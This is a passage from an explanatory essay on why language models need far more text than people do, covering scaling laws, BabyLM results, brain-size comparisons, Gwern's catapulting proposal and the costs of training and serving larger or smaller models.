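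In these experiments, making a network larger is one way to get more out of a text, but a small network can get much of the same benefit by other means. This counts somewhat against the idea that human efficiency comes from size. However, nobody has shown that those other means can produce the larger gains needed for human-level competence.

### Hiding some of the words

Xu and colleagues looked for another way to stop a network from memorising. They show it each passage twice, once as written and once with a random share of the tokens blanked out, and ask it to predict the next token both times. The loss that training minimises is

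L(x) + λ × L(x̃),

where x is the passage, x̃ is the version with blanks and λ sets how much the second exercise counts. The blanks change from one epoch to the next, so the network never gets quite the same exercise again and can't rely on one telltale phrase to identify the passage.

This masking helped a little at all five network sizes they tried, from 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On 100 million tokens, the largest network's loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317, while the smallest network's fell by only 0.006. (These losses are lower than Kim and colleagues' results on twice as much text, which suggests that the two teams' scales are not comparable.) Xu and colleagues estimate that at 200 to 400 million tokens, adding masking to strong weight decay helps as much as having 1.28 to 1.34 times as much text.

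Their most striking test result was on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, where masking raised the largest network's score from 45.1 to 55.3 per cent. Guessing scores 50 per cent, so the result calls for caution, since the network went from somewhat worse than chance to somewhat better. On most of the other tests, scores with and without masking were within about two points of each other. Xu and colleagues treat these tests as only a coarse check.

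The study also corrects an earlier claim. Several teams had reported that diffusion language models, which learn by filling in blanks anywhere in a passage, get more from a small corpus than ordinary models that predict the next token. Xu and colleagues reproduced the result for networks of 257 million parameters with the usual weight decay, where the diffusion model reached 3.60 and the ordinary one 3.88. With strong weight decay, the ordinary model improved to 3.42 and the diffusion model to 3.48. Most of the supposed advantage had come from comparing the new method with a badly regularised version of the old one. (The diffusion figure is only an upper bound on that model's true loss, so the last two numbers don't show which is better.)

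They also tested the scaling law itself. In the Chinchilla law, moving from 100 to 400 million tokens should lower the loss by the same amount for every network. In their 20 combinations of size and corpus, larger networks gained more from the extra text. They therefore proposed a law in which size and data interact:

L(N, U) = E + [A/N^ρ + B/U^(ρ/(1+α))]^(α/ρ)

U is the number of tokens in the training text, not counting repeats, and ρ sets how sharply the network goes from being limited by its size to being limited by its text. The constants differ from those in the Chinchilla law. When both laws were fitted to the three smaller corpora and used to predict the losses on 400 million tokens, the new law was typically off by 0.006 nats and the Chinchilla law by 0.031. The new law also fitted Kim and colleagues' measurements about five times more closely than the Chinchilla law did.

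So the Chinchilla law is wrong about small, repeated corpora, but the error is in the same direction that Videau and colleagues found at Meta, and it doesn't favor training a giant network on little text.

### The BabyLM contest

The BabyLM Challenge has tested far more methods on human-sized corpora than either team has. Its main track allows 100 million words and a smaller one allows 10 million. There is no limit on the number of parameters. The organizers supply a corpus with about 28 million words of speech to children, 26 million from children's books, 22 million from film subtitles and 15 million from a simplified Wikipedia. Most of the rest is recorded conversation. Entrants may use other text if they keep to the word limit.

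In the early rounds, entrants could train a network on the corpus as many times as they liked. In 2024 the entries that used more computation scored higher, which favored teams with better equipment, and some networks read each sentence hundreds of times, which no child does. Since 2025, a network in the main track may read at most a billion words including repeats, or ten passes through the corpus. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) keeps that limit for the 2026 round and adds a track for English, Dutch and Chinese. Entrants may also use a larger model as a teacher, but it may pass on only text or scores. If a network learns from its teacher's probabilities, the words the teacher trained on count towards the limit, because the network could otherwise benefit from trillions of extra words.

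The most successful entries changed what the network has to predict. GPT-BERT, the winner in 2024, learns both to predict the next token and to fill in blanks. In 2025 a diffusion model won the main track's prize for language tasks, and a method that blanks out the tokens the network finds hardest won the same prize in the smaller track. All three hide part of the text, as Xu and colleagues did later. Curriculum learning, which gives the network easier text first, as parents do, has been the most popular idea but much less effective.

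Progress has not been steady. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, reran GPT-BERT under the ten-epoch limit as a baseline for new entries. In the main track, its best version averaged 63.0 on the language tasks, and no new entry beat it. The winning entry, a diffusion model, averaged 58.4, and a plain GPT-2 averaged 55.4.

### How close the contest's models come to people

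How close the best models come to people depends on the test, but on grammar they are close. Wilcox, Hu and colleagues (2025) report in *Bigger is not always better* that the best entries in the first round were only a few percentage points short of people at judging whether sentences are acceptable. In 2025, some entries did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, the test with pairs of sentences. The best English score on BLiMP was 80.75 per cent in a May 2026 snapshot of the leaderboard, according to *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026).

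On tasks that depend on meaning, the models are much weaker. Charpentier and colleagues found that the models still fell short of people on GLUE, a collection of tasks such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. On EWoK, which tests basic knowledge of the world, most models scored within a few points of the 50 expected from guessing. *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) found a best main-track score of 59.5 on the 2026 leaderboard. Charpentier and colleagues also describe a study in which models trained on 100 million words did far worse than children at detecting when a speaker breaks the ordinary rules of conversation, for example by giving an irrelevant answer.

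The BabyLM organizers hoped to simplify their tests by giving models instructions in a prompt instead of fine-tuning them for each task, but the models couldn't learn reliably from their context. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier work in which the parts of a network that make this possible formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training. A BabyLM entry is trained on at most about 1.3 billion, including repeats. Amodei's reply to the puzzle of human efficiency was that trained models learn very quickly from their context. If that skill takes billions of tokens to develop, a network trained on only as many words as a person encounters may never acquire it. No one has tested whether a much larger network would acquire it sooner.

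### Whether size or extra computation won

The contest gives little support to the view that size is what matters, but it doesn't test that view well because most entries have only about 10 to 300 million parameters. In the 2026 round, *Looped GPT-BERT* (2026) describes a 12-million-parameter network that reuses the same layers several times. Trained on 10 million words, the network scored 71.2 on BLiMP, compared with 65.2 for a GPT-2 ten times its size. Its overall score was lower than the GPT-2's, at 35.4 compared with 37.4.

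Some larger entries have also done well. The networks in *Relational Attention for Data-Efficient Language Modeling* had 123 to 304 million parameters, and one of them beat the official GPT-2, which has 98 million, on eight of nine tests. But they used a different design and training method, and the paper warns against treating the comparison as a test of size. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, recommend large networks, and theirs ranked first in the multilingual track when they submitted it, 11 points above the baseline. That gain came from several changes made together, including having existing language models summarise and translate the corpus. Those models had learned from far more text than any child meets.

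Extra computation mattered more when it allowed more epochs. After the organizers capped the number of epochs in 2025, they found no strong relation between computation and score in either text-only track. This agrees with the Stanford results, in which rereading a fixed corpus improved a network up to a point, after which further improvement required a better method.

Some contest entries have also tested two proposed explanations for human efficiency, that people learn through their senses and through conversation. According to Choshen and colleagues, no entry trained on both pictures and text has beaten the organizers' own picture-and-text models, and no entry that learned from a teacher's feedback has beaten the text-only entries. Few teams tried either approach, and the 2025 round had only one entry with pictures, so these results are weak evidence against the explanations. They do suggest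 that adding captioned photographs to a small language model is not enough.

### A more hopeful extrapolation from video

A similar extrapolation for vision gives a much more modest answer. Orhan (2023), in *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition capacity with human-like visual experience*, trained networks to fill in hidden parts of the picture in long, continuous videos, mostly filmed from the camera wearer's point of view. The largest network had 633 million parameters, and the largest training set was about 5,000 hours. Orhan increased network size, the amount of video and picture sharpness together, and estimated that a network of 2.5 billion parameters trained on 20,000 hours of sharper video would recognize objects in ImageNet photographs about as well as people do.

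Twenty thousand hours is less than three and a half years of seeing at 16 waking hours a day. The extrapolation is also short, at about four times the parameters and four times the video of the largest experiment, whereas the language question requires thousands of times less text. But it assumes the data grows along with the network, so it doesn't show that size can replace data. Naming what is in a photograph is also a narrower skill than using a language. Orhan's result is good evidence that one part of human learning doesn't require an enormous network, but it doesn't settle whether other parts do.

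### Why the savings cannot be multiplied

The savings reported in different papers may not multiply when the methods are combined, but their product would be large. Kim and colleagues report another large saving, a factor of 17.5, from a test on mathematics. They further trained Llama models with 3 billion parameters on 4 billion tokens of mathematical text, and an ensemble of eight did slightly better than a single model given the full 73 billion tokens with the original settings. Multiplying 17.5 by the joint recipe's 5.17, by 1.3 for masking and by the almost hundredfold saving from the 2020 learning curves gives nearly 12,000. On paper, that is enough to shrink Chinchilla's training set to the lower human budget.

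The product of these factors is meaningless because each was measured against a different baseline. The joint recipe already assumes infinitely large networks, so multiplying its factor by the 2020 figure counts the benefit of size twice. Xu and colleagues measured masking on single networks, and an ensemble may already have removed some of the same errors. The Llama model in the mathematics test had already read trillions of tokens, so the test is comparable to an educated person learning a new subject, not to a child learning to talk. To measure the combined gain, researchers would have to use the methods together in one experiment and compare the result with a single baseline.

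Using only one factor is safer. If the joint recipe's fivefold saving holds at 400 million tokens, as Kim and colleagues found, then it gets as much from those tokens, the upper end of a person's budget, as the standard recipe gets from about 2 billion. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion, roughly 700 times as many. The true gap is somewhat smaller, because Chinchilla saw its tokens only once, while the standard recipe repeats its text. But even if repetition made each of the standard recipe's tokens as useful as ten tokens seen once, Chinchilla would still have had nearly 70 times as much data.

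The modest target looks much closer. The 100-million-parameter model used as a stand-in for human prediction was trained on 2 billion tokens. The standard recipe should do at least as well with that much text, since it can use a larger network and read everything more than once. The joint recipe is an extrapolation to infinite size, but five real networks with 7 billion parameters in total achieved a data-efficiency factor of 3.75. If that factor held at 400 million tokens, they would do as well as the standard recipe does with about 1.5 billion. So a group of networks may already come close to predicting text as well as a person, after training on no more words than a well-read teenager has met. The group would have fewer parameters in total than the 17 billion that a single network would need under the refitted Chinchilla law.

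## Comparing the answer with the size of the brain

The human brain may be close to a network of 100 trillion parameters trained on a few hundred million tokens, which nobody has yet built. It has many more connections than Chinchilla has parameters, and it learns a language from about 130 to 400 million tokens. If its size explains how little text it needs, a network should not have to be much larger than a brain to learn from that little text, and the straight-line estimate of 10²¹ parameters is far too high. This reasoning works only if brains and language models follow similar laws and brain size can be converted into parameters.

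### Counting the connections

A synapse is the junction where one neuron passes signals to another. Synapses are the nearest thing in the brain to parameters, because learning changes their strength. The brain has about 86 billion neurons, and estimates usually give each one 1,000 to 10,000 synapses. That makes roughly 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses (10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵).

About 70 billion of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum, which helps to coordinate movement, and most of those have only about five synapses each. The cortex, the folded outer layer that is mainly responsible for perception, language and planning, has about 16 billion neurons. At 1,000 synapses per neuron, it has about 16 trillion connections.

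Broca's and Wernicke's areas, the regions most closely tied to producing and understanding speech, take up perhaps 6 per cent of the cortex, which would be between 400 billion and a trillion synapses. This probably undercounts the synapses people use for language, since following a conversation also requires hearing, memory and general knowledge.

The table treats each synapse as one parameter. The last column gives the loss that the refitted Chinchilla law predicts for a network of that size after one pass through 400 million tokens.

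| Part of the brain | Synapses | Multiple of Chinchilla's size | Tokens needed at 20 per synapse | Predicted loss on 400 million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language areas | 0.4 to 1 trillion | 6 to 14 | 8 to 20 trillion | 3.34 to 3.35 |
| Cortex, low estimate | 16 trillion | 230 | 320 trillion | 3.32 |
| Whole brain, low estimate | 100 trillion | 1,400 | 2,000 trillion | 3.31 |
| Whole brain, high estimate | 1,000 trillion | 14,000 | 20,000 trillion | 3.31 |

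The synapse count varies by a factor of 2,500 across the table, but the predicted loss changes by only 0.04 nats and stays more than a nat above Chinchilla's. Explaining human learning by size therefore requires a different scaling law, and a more precise synapse count would not help.

### What a synapse is worth

A synapse may be worth less than a parameter. It is noisy and probably holds only a few bits of information, while parameters usually have 16 or 32 bits during training. Neurons also misfire and die, so the brain may need several synapses to do the job of one reliable parameter. A language model also applies the same parameters at every position in a passage. The brain has no obvious way to copy a synapse from one place to another, so it may have to learn the same pattern separately in each part of the visual field.

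There are also reasons to think a synapse is worth more than one parameter. Its strength can change over seconds as well as years, so one connection may hold both a temporary and a permanent memory. The branches through which a neuron receives signals may also combine them in more complicated ways than the weighted sum in an artificial network. Gwern's essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* says that many people read the neuroscience as implying thousands of parameters per synapse. At a thousand each, the brain would have 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ parameters, still at least a thousand times fewer than the straight-line estimate.

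Gwern finds the higher conversion hard to believe. It would make GPT-3 less than a hundred-thousandth the size of a brain, and GPT-3 seems to know and do more than that size would suggest. Developers can also shrink such models a great deal after training without making them much worse. He argues that the brain either wastes most of its connections or needs them for something other than storing what it knows.

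### The case for size

In the 2023 interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, Patel asked Amodei whether the inefficiency of language models should worry anyone. Amodei called it one of the remaining mysteries. He estimated that models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain, counting synapses, but were trained on three to four orders of magnitude more data than a person receives. He compared this mismatch to the 1887 Michelson–Morley experiment, which tried to detect the Earth's motion through the ether and produced a result that physicists of the time could not explain.

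Amodei mentioned the large amount of visual information people take in and said that some factor might be missing from the analogy. He did not offer size as the solution, but the two gaps are in the directions the learning curves would suggest, since the larger learner needs less data. There is also a biological reason a brain might be built this way. A child who needed twice as many words would need a longer childhood or much more talk, while extra neurons require more food and make birth more difficult. Where experience is the scarce resource, evolution could have favoured a brain far larger than the most compute-efficient learner.

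If size explains why people need so few words, its effect must be much stronger in brains than in any network so far. A brain with 100 trillion synapses is 1,400 times larger than Chinchilla, and the upper human budget is 3,500 times smaller than Chinchilla's training set. For size alone to account for that difference, every tenfold increase would have to cut the tokens needed about 13-fold, or about sevenfold if the brain has 1,000 trillion synapses. In Kaplan and colleagues' fitted learning curves, a thousandfold increase over the compute-efficient size cuts the tokens needed only 8.5-fold.

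The brain may also learn with less computation than a large language model. Patel cited an estimate of 10²⁵ operations for training GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, and one of 10¹⁴ for a human brain from birth to age 20. The second figure makes sense only as a rate per second, which comes to about 6 × 10²² operations over 20 years, or about 160 times fewer than GPT-4. Under the Chinchilla law, an oversized learner needs less data than a balanced one but more computation. If the brain needs less data and less computation, then the brain does not follow that law. But estimates of the brain's computing rate are so uncertain that there could easily be no gap in computation.

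Amodei doubted that the puzzle mattered. He had once used biological analogies, but now that there were models to examine, he preferred to measure their abilities directly. He took the same view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2026. That is reasonable when trillions of tokens are available, but it leaves open what a much larger network could do with fewer.

### The catapult proposal

Gwern gives the most detailed account of how size could make a network as data-efficient as a person. He argues that ordinary training makes a network memorise too well. We can picture each setting of the parameters as a point on a landscape, with the loss as its height. Training moves downhill and soon settles in a nearby valley, where the network combines memorised facts with statistical shortcuts. These work on similar text but fail on unfamiliar problems. The settings that capture the underlying rule may lie in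 a distant valley, and with little data, nothing pushes the network out of the first one.

Gwern proposes making the network so large that smooth paths connect the valleys, then pushing it along them with a high learning rate, which means that each update moves the parameters a long way. In this process, which he calls catapulting, the rate rises and falls in cycles. A high rate throws the network out of its current solution, and a lower rate lets it settle into a new and possibly better one. Each cycle disturbs the precise settings that memorised details depend on, so the network keeps little of the text's wording and is left with more general rules.

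The idea draws on an effect called grokking. In the original experiments, a small network memorised a set of arithmetic answers but failed on every problem it had not seen. When the researchers kept training it long after it had memorised them all, it sometimes began to solve the unseen problems too, because it had replaced its memorised answers with a general method. Weight decay made this more likely.

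Gwern suggests a network with more than 10 trillion parameters, possibly more than 100 trillion, trained on about 100 million words. He reasons that GPT-4-level models have about a trillion parameters, and that networks that grok are usually several orders of magnitude larger than their task seems to require. He also cites a theory that a network needs far more parameters to keep small changes in its input from altering its answers than it needs to fit its data. By his reading, a model like GPT-3 might need 100 trillion. This matches the low estimate for the number of synapses in the brain, but both figures are guesses, so the match is not much evidence.

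The text would have to be unusually varied, with near-duplicates removed, so that the network gained as little as possible from memorising it. Gwern would train the network on the same text more than once if necessary, which he compares to the way people replay memories. He also prefers many narrow layers to a few wide ones, because wide networks tend to memorise more.

### What catapulting would explain

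The proposal would explain several differences between people and language models. A model can sometimes recite a page after one reading, while most people need deliberate practice to do that and remember almost nothing of early childhood. If the brain keeps reusing its connections to search for better rules, it would lose details in this way. It might also predict most words worse than GPT-2 but still do better on the few that depend on understanding.

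Gwern applies the same idea to adversarial examples, tiny changes to a picture that make a network misclassify it but hardly affect people. In his view, a network that relies on shortcuts is easily fooled when a shortcut fails. He also compares a child's development to the cycles in the learning rate. Children learning sarcasm, for example, get it badly wrong for a time before they master it.

Sleep may also fit this account. According to one theory, synapses grow stronger as people learn during the day, and sleep shrinks them all, much as weight decay shrinks a network's parameters. Gwern sees savants as people whose brains have stayed closer to memorising. His example is Kim Peek, who reportedly memorised books read to him before he was two but could not explain many common proverbs as an adult.

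Long childhoods are a problem for any simple explanation based on size. If larger learners need fewer examples, animals with large brains ought to grow up quickly, but apes, elephants and whales take years. Gwern answers that catapulting needs many updates in sequence, however much a learner gets from each example. This is consistent with his theory, but slow growth and the time it takes to acquire social skills could also explain long childhoods.

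Evidence from brain damage is harder to interpret. Gwern points out that people can lose a lot of brain tissue early in life, even a whole hemisphere, and still develop surprisingly well, and that brain volume has only a modest effect on intelligence. He infers that the brain has many more connections than its knowledge requires. The hemisphere cases also suggest that a person can learn a language with half the usual 100 trillion connections. But that is still 50 trillion, so these cases don't show what would happen with a thousand times fewer.

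Gwern's account explains sleep, savants and sarcasm by loose analogy, so it risks fitting almost anything. Each observation has other possible explanations, and Gwern chose these observations because they suited the idea. He labels his confidence "unlikely" and reports finding essentially no research on language models with more than 10 trillion parameters or on cyclical learning rates in large language models.

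### How to test it

Gwern proposes starting with arithmetic, because new problems are easy to generate and a correct method exists. Researchers would hold the hardest 0.1 per cent of problems out of training, such as sums with more digits than any in the training data. They would then compare the scaling exponents of a catapulted network and a conventionally trained one on these problems as both grow. He would ignore the average score, because the conventional network may do better on it by memorising. If the catapulted network improves faster as it grows, it will eventually overtake the other even from a worse start. Researchers could then inspect it to see whether it carries out a real method of addition.

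The idea could also be tested on images, with less compute. Gwern predicts that even a small image classifier could resist adversarial examples if it trained for a long time with an unusual learning-rate schedule. He says that most other theories of adversarial examples don't predict this, so a clear success would count in favour of catapulting. But it would support the training method more than the need for a giant network.

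Language would be a much harder test. For a network with 100 trillion parameters, trained on 400 million tokens, to match Chinchilla's loss, the data term of the refitted law would have to shrink by about 37 per cent with every tenfold increase in size beyond a billion parameters. The Stanford experiments with strong weight decay give the idea only limited support, because increasing the size had almost stopped helping by 1.4 billion parameters. Catapulting may begin only at a much larger size or with a much higher learning rate, and no existing experiment rules that out.

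A catapulted network might also never match Chinchilla's loss, because much of that loss depends on names, facts and habits of phrasing that the network would forget or never have seen. The network could then reason like a person while its loss stayed above the floor. The scaling law would still predict the loss correctly, but the loss would not measure how well the network reasons. Gwern suspects that researchers will need a new test that rewards generalisation and penalises memorising.

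### Whether the brain is too big for its data

The scaling laws pair a human-sized corpus with a very small network. Nardo (2022), in *How should DeepMind's Chinchilla revise our AI forecasts?*, writes one version of Hoffmann and colleagues' optimum as

log N = 0.46V + 0.123 and log D = 0.54V − 0.123,

where the logarithms are to base 10 and V is the logarithm of N × D. Setting D to 400 million gives about 36 million parameters. The rule of 20 tokens per parameter gives 20 million, and the refitted law gives 14 million. A brain with 100 trillion synapses is therefore about three to seven million times larger than the network that the laws would pair with its text.

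Under the same laws, a network of 100 trillion parameters would be trained on between 1.3 and 15 quadrillion tokens. That is at least 90,000 times the roughly 14 billion tokens a person would read in 80 years at 250 words a minute, day and night.

Some people conclude that the brain is too big for the data it gets in a lifetime. Their comparison with whales and elephants is weak evidence for this. These animals have room for much larger heads but seem to have broadly similar numbers of neurons to humans, which could be because a larger brain needs more food. The human brain already uses a fifth to a quarter of the body's energy.

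The conclusion also depends on mixing up two meanings of "too big". The Chinchilla optimum is the best size for a given amount of computation, so a brain can be far larger than that and still be the best size for an animal that has little experience to learn from.

That defence explains why a brain might be larger than the rule suggests, but not why it would be millions of times larger. On 400 million tokens, going from one trillion connections to 100 trillion lowers the loss predicted by the refitted law by only 0.026 nats. So small an improvement would hardly justify the extra food an animal would need. Either the extra connections serve vision, movement and other abilities, or the law is wrong about how much extra connections help a brain.

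### Why the ratio depends on the units

A more basic objection is that the ratio of 20 tokens per parameter has no meaning outside the system in which researchers measured it. Hoffmann and colleagues counted each token as one piece of data. They could equally have counted each passage of 1,000 tokens as one piece, since a model can process a whole passage at once. The number of pieces, D′, would then be D/1,000, and the data term would become

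B/D^β = B′/D′^β, where B′ = B/1,000^β.

If one piece of data were equivalent to a thousand tokens, B in the refitted law would fall from 2,085 to about 167, and every predicted loss would stay the same. The best ratio would be 0.02 pieces of data per parameter instead of 20 tokens per parameter. Likewise, if one synapse is equivalent to a thousand parameters, the law keeps the same form with a different A.

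For language models this makes no practical difference, because everyone can count tokens and parameters the same way. A brain has no agreed unit for either. Its data could be counted in words, seconds of experience or signals from the eye, and the choice affects whether it seems to have too little data or plenty. Even with agreed units, A and B can differ between kinds of learner, so two systems can improve at the same rate as they grow and still need very different amounts of data for their size.

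The brain is also only one observation, while the Chinchilla law has five constants. Even if E, α and β were the same for brains as for Transformers, a single reliable measurement of human loss would fit many combinations of A and B. If B were small, a person would learn well from little text even with a modest brain. If B were larger, no brain would be large enough, and the size and data terms would have to interact in some way that the law leaves out. Knowing the number of synapses does not help to choose between these possibilities.

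### The same learner with a better start

The evolutionary head start that Amodei described could explain the mismatch even if size plays no role. A common reply is that the genome is too small to hold the results of much learning. It has about three billion letters of two bits each, or six billion bits, which is too few to specify 100 trillion synapses individually.

At 16 bits per token, a person's 400 million tokens of text come to 6.4 billion bits, almost exactly the size of the genome. This match means little by itself, because much of the genome has nothing to do with the brain and text can be compressed. But a small part of the genome could still replace a great deal of text if it shaped what the brain attends to and how it learns. A few pages of code can specify a Transformer, and they make a large difference to how much it learns.

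Gwern is sceptical of this explanation too. Some prey animals can run within hours of birth, while a human baby takes more than 5,000 hours to start crawling, which is hard to reconcile with rich built-in knowledge. He also points out that researchers have been proposing learning rules for the brain since 1949, and that none beats backpropagation, the method that trains artificial networks. These points are evidence against ready-made skills and the rules people have tried so far, but weaker evidence against innate preferences that help a child learn, or a rule that nobody has thought of.

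The brain is more useful as evidence that learning from this little text is possible. In a comment on Nardo's post, Jacob Cannell calls human brains a proof of concept for training with orders of magnitude less data. Nardo adds that models use their parameters about as efficiently as brains do but use data much less efficiently, so data efficiency has the most room for improvement. Another commenter answers that people can know an improvement is possible without knowing how to make it, and that research can stall for years while they look for the missing idea.

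People learn language from relatively few words, but they have inherited structure, senses and other people to talk to as well as a large brain, so their example doesn't show that size alone is enough. To isolate the effect of size, researchers would have to vary it while keeping everything else the same, which they can do with networks but not with children.

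## Costing the larger model: training, running and the alternatives

Training a network with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND operations, so even a giant network can take little computation to train if it sees very little text. Running it takes about 2N operations for every token it reads or writes, however little text it learned from. Whether it makes sense to use a larger network instead of more text therefore depends on how much people will use the network and what the extra text would have cost.

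### Two rules for counting operations

Running a trained network takes a third as many operations per token as training it, because its weights no longer change.

In the talk *Human Level AI by 2030?*, Jared Kaplan put the largest training runs at about 10²⁵ operations and the most expensive published ones at around $100 million, which implies a price of roughly $10 per 10¹⁸ operations. This estimate is crude and dates from when Nvidia's H100 was the best chip available, so the dollar amounts below are probably too high for today, but the ratios between them don't depend on the price. At that price, Chinchilla's 5.9 × 10²³ training operations would cost about $6 million.

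When text is free and plentiful, Chinchilla's balance between model size and data reaches a given loss with the least training computation, because at that balance 1 per cent more parameters and 1 per cent more tokens require the same extra computation and reduce the loss equally. DeepMind's earlier model Gopher was far from this balance, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about the same computation as Gopher, and it beat Gopher on a wide range of tests while needing a quarter as much computation to run.

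### The price of matching Chinchilla on less text

The table estimates the cost of larger models that match Chinchilla's loss with fewer training tokens. The first row instead shows a model with half of Chinchilla's parameters, trained on more text. The estimates use the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues. They assume that users send and receive 10 trillion tokens over the model's life, and that each operation costs the same in serving as in training.

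| Training tokens | Training operations, relative to Chinchilla | Cost of training | Cost of serving 10 trillion tokens | Total, relative to Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 trillion | 1.3 | $8 million | $7 million | 0.74 |
| 1.4 trillion (Chinchilla) | 1 | $6 million | $14 million | 1 |
| 700 billion | 1.2 | $7 million | $34 million | 2.1 |
| 350 billion | 3.7 | $22 million | $210 million | 12 |
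| 280 billion | 9.6 | $56 million | $670 million | 37 |
| 233 billion | 42 | $250 million | $3.6 billion | 190 |
| 200 billion | 1,200 | $7.3 billion | $120 billion | 6,500 |

Halving the text adds about a fifth to the compute needed for training, which is worthwhile if text is hard to get. Training on a quarter of the text takes nearly four times as much compute, and the requirement rises steeply as the amount of text approaches the token floor. The original 2022 constants give higher multiples, 1.9 at half the tokens and 33 at a quarter.

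Using a larger model and less text affects the cost of serving more than the cost of training. A model that matches Chinchilla's quality with half the text needs 2.4 times as many parameters, so each token costs 2.4 times as much to serve. For 10 trillion served tokens, the model of Chinchilla's quality that is cheapest to train and serve has about 35 billion parameters and is trained on 2.6 times as much text as Chinchilla.

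One pass through a human-sized corpus of 400 million tokens with a brain-sized network of 100 trillion parameters would take 2.4 × 10²³ operations. That would cost about $2.4 million, less than half the cost of training Chinchilla. But the network would cost about $2,000 per million tokens to run, compared with $1.40 for Chinchilla, and at two bytes per parameter, its weights would fill 2,500 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. Even so, computation is not what stops anyone from trying Gwern's proposal, although many passes would multiply the training cost. At the straight-line estimate of 10²¹ parameters, however, a single pass would cost $24 trillion, and the finished network would cost $20,000 for each token it wrote.

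### Why developers build smaller models

The argument for going below Chinchilla's size comes from Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training budget and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team, at the software company Databricks, fixed the loss instead and looked for the model that reaches it with the fewest operations over its whole life. In symbols, they minimise

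6ND + 2NS,

where S is the number of tokens the model will serve. The developer has to guess S before training starts. If S is small compared with D, the answer is close to Chinchilla's. As S grows, the second term pulls N down, and the model has to read more text to make up for the lost parameters.

If a model must match the quality of a balanced one with 7 billion parameters and will serve 100 billion tokens, the best choice is only slightly smaller, with 6 billion parameters and 18 per cent more training text. If it must match a balanced 30-billion-parameter model and will serve 10 trillion tokens, the best choice has 13.6 billion parameters and 2.84 times the training text, and it uses 28 per cent fewer operations in total.

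Counting operations understates the advantage of small models, because an operation costs more when a model is in use than during training. In training, a chip typically does useful work at 40 to 60 per cent of its top speed. When a model writes, it produces one token at a time and the chip spends most of its time waiting for weights to arrive from memory, so useful work can fall to about 1 per cent of top speed. When this difference is included, a Chinchilla-sized model that serves 2 trillion tokens costs 36 per cent more than the cheapest model of the same quality, even though it uses only 1.3 per cent more operations than the model that needs the fewest. The serving costs in the table above are therefore more likely to be too low than too high, at least for long answers.

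Sardana and colleagues tested whether small models keep learning as they are given more text. They trained 47 models with 150 million to 6 billion parameters, on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text. Loss kept falling throughout, although only the smallest model went beyond 1,000 tokens per parameter. An earlier analyst had proposed a critical size, about 30 per cent of the balanced size, below which no amount of text would be enough, but they saw no sign of one. Still, the Chinchilla law implies that a model with fewer than about 11 billion parameters could never match Chinchilla's loss, and loss can keep falling for a long time as it approaches a limit.

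The estimated limit on how much text a larger network can save depends heavily on which runs go into the fit. When Sardana and colleagues refitted the Chinchilla formula to all 47 of these runs, they got smaller exponents, 0.18 for size and 0.24 for data. With those exponents, an infinitely large network could match a balanced one on about 34 times less text, instead of seven times less. Fitting only the runs with up to 100 tokens per parameter raises the factor to about 1,700, but that fit also puts the irreducible loss at 0.17 nats, which is implausibly low for text. None of the 47 runs had fewer than 10 tokens per parameter, so they are poor evidence about large networks trained on little text.

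Newer ways of using models strengthen the case for small ones. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) extends the calculation to systems that generate several answers to each question, which improves the results but multiplies the tokens served. Serving capacity is also scarce, and demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than the supply of computing power to produce them, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

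### Tokens per parameter in 2025 and 2026

Developers of open models, whose weights anyone can download, have followed this logic. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters, the ones a model uses for each token, has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022, and that by August 2025 recent models had about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio. The table draws on a list of models kept by Epoch AI and on the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a personal web page of figures from developers' reports. Many of these models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the last column divides by active parameters.

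| Model | Released | Parameters, total and active | Training tokens | Tokens per total parameter | Tokens per active parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | March 2022 | 70 billion, all active | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 400 billion, 17 billion | 22 trillion | 55 | 1,300 |
| Qwen 3 235B | May 2025 | 235 billion, 22 billion | 36 trillion | 153 | 1,600 |
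| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 15 | 480 |
| EXAONE 4.0 32B | July 2025 | 32 billion, all active | 14 trillion | 440 | 440 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 1 trillion, 32 billion | 30.5 trillion | 29 | 950 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | 744 billion, 40 billion | 28.5 trillion | 38 | 710 |

The smallest models are trained on the most tokens per parameter. The 0.9-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), designed for devices with little memory, was trained on 5.03 trillion tokens, or about 5,700 per parameter. The smallest Qwen 3 model was trained on 60,000 per parameter, six times the highest ratio Sardana and colleagues tested.

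These token counts are only roughly comparable. About half of Kimi K2.5's total comes from further training on a mixture of text and images, and tokenisers divide text differently. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model trained on 12.5 trillion tokens, but its tokeniser can put several words into one token. The same text would come to more than 15 trillion tokens with any of the tokenisers its developers compared it with.

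Whether these models are overtrained also depends on whether we count active or total parameters. Kimi K2 was trained on 24 times as many tokens per active parameter as Chinchilla, but slightly fewer per total parameter. The first figure is more relevant to a developer concerned with the cost of each operation, but a network's capacity to store what it learns depends on all its parameters, including those that are unused for most tokens.

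### Using only part of the network

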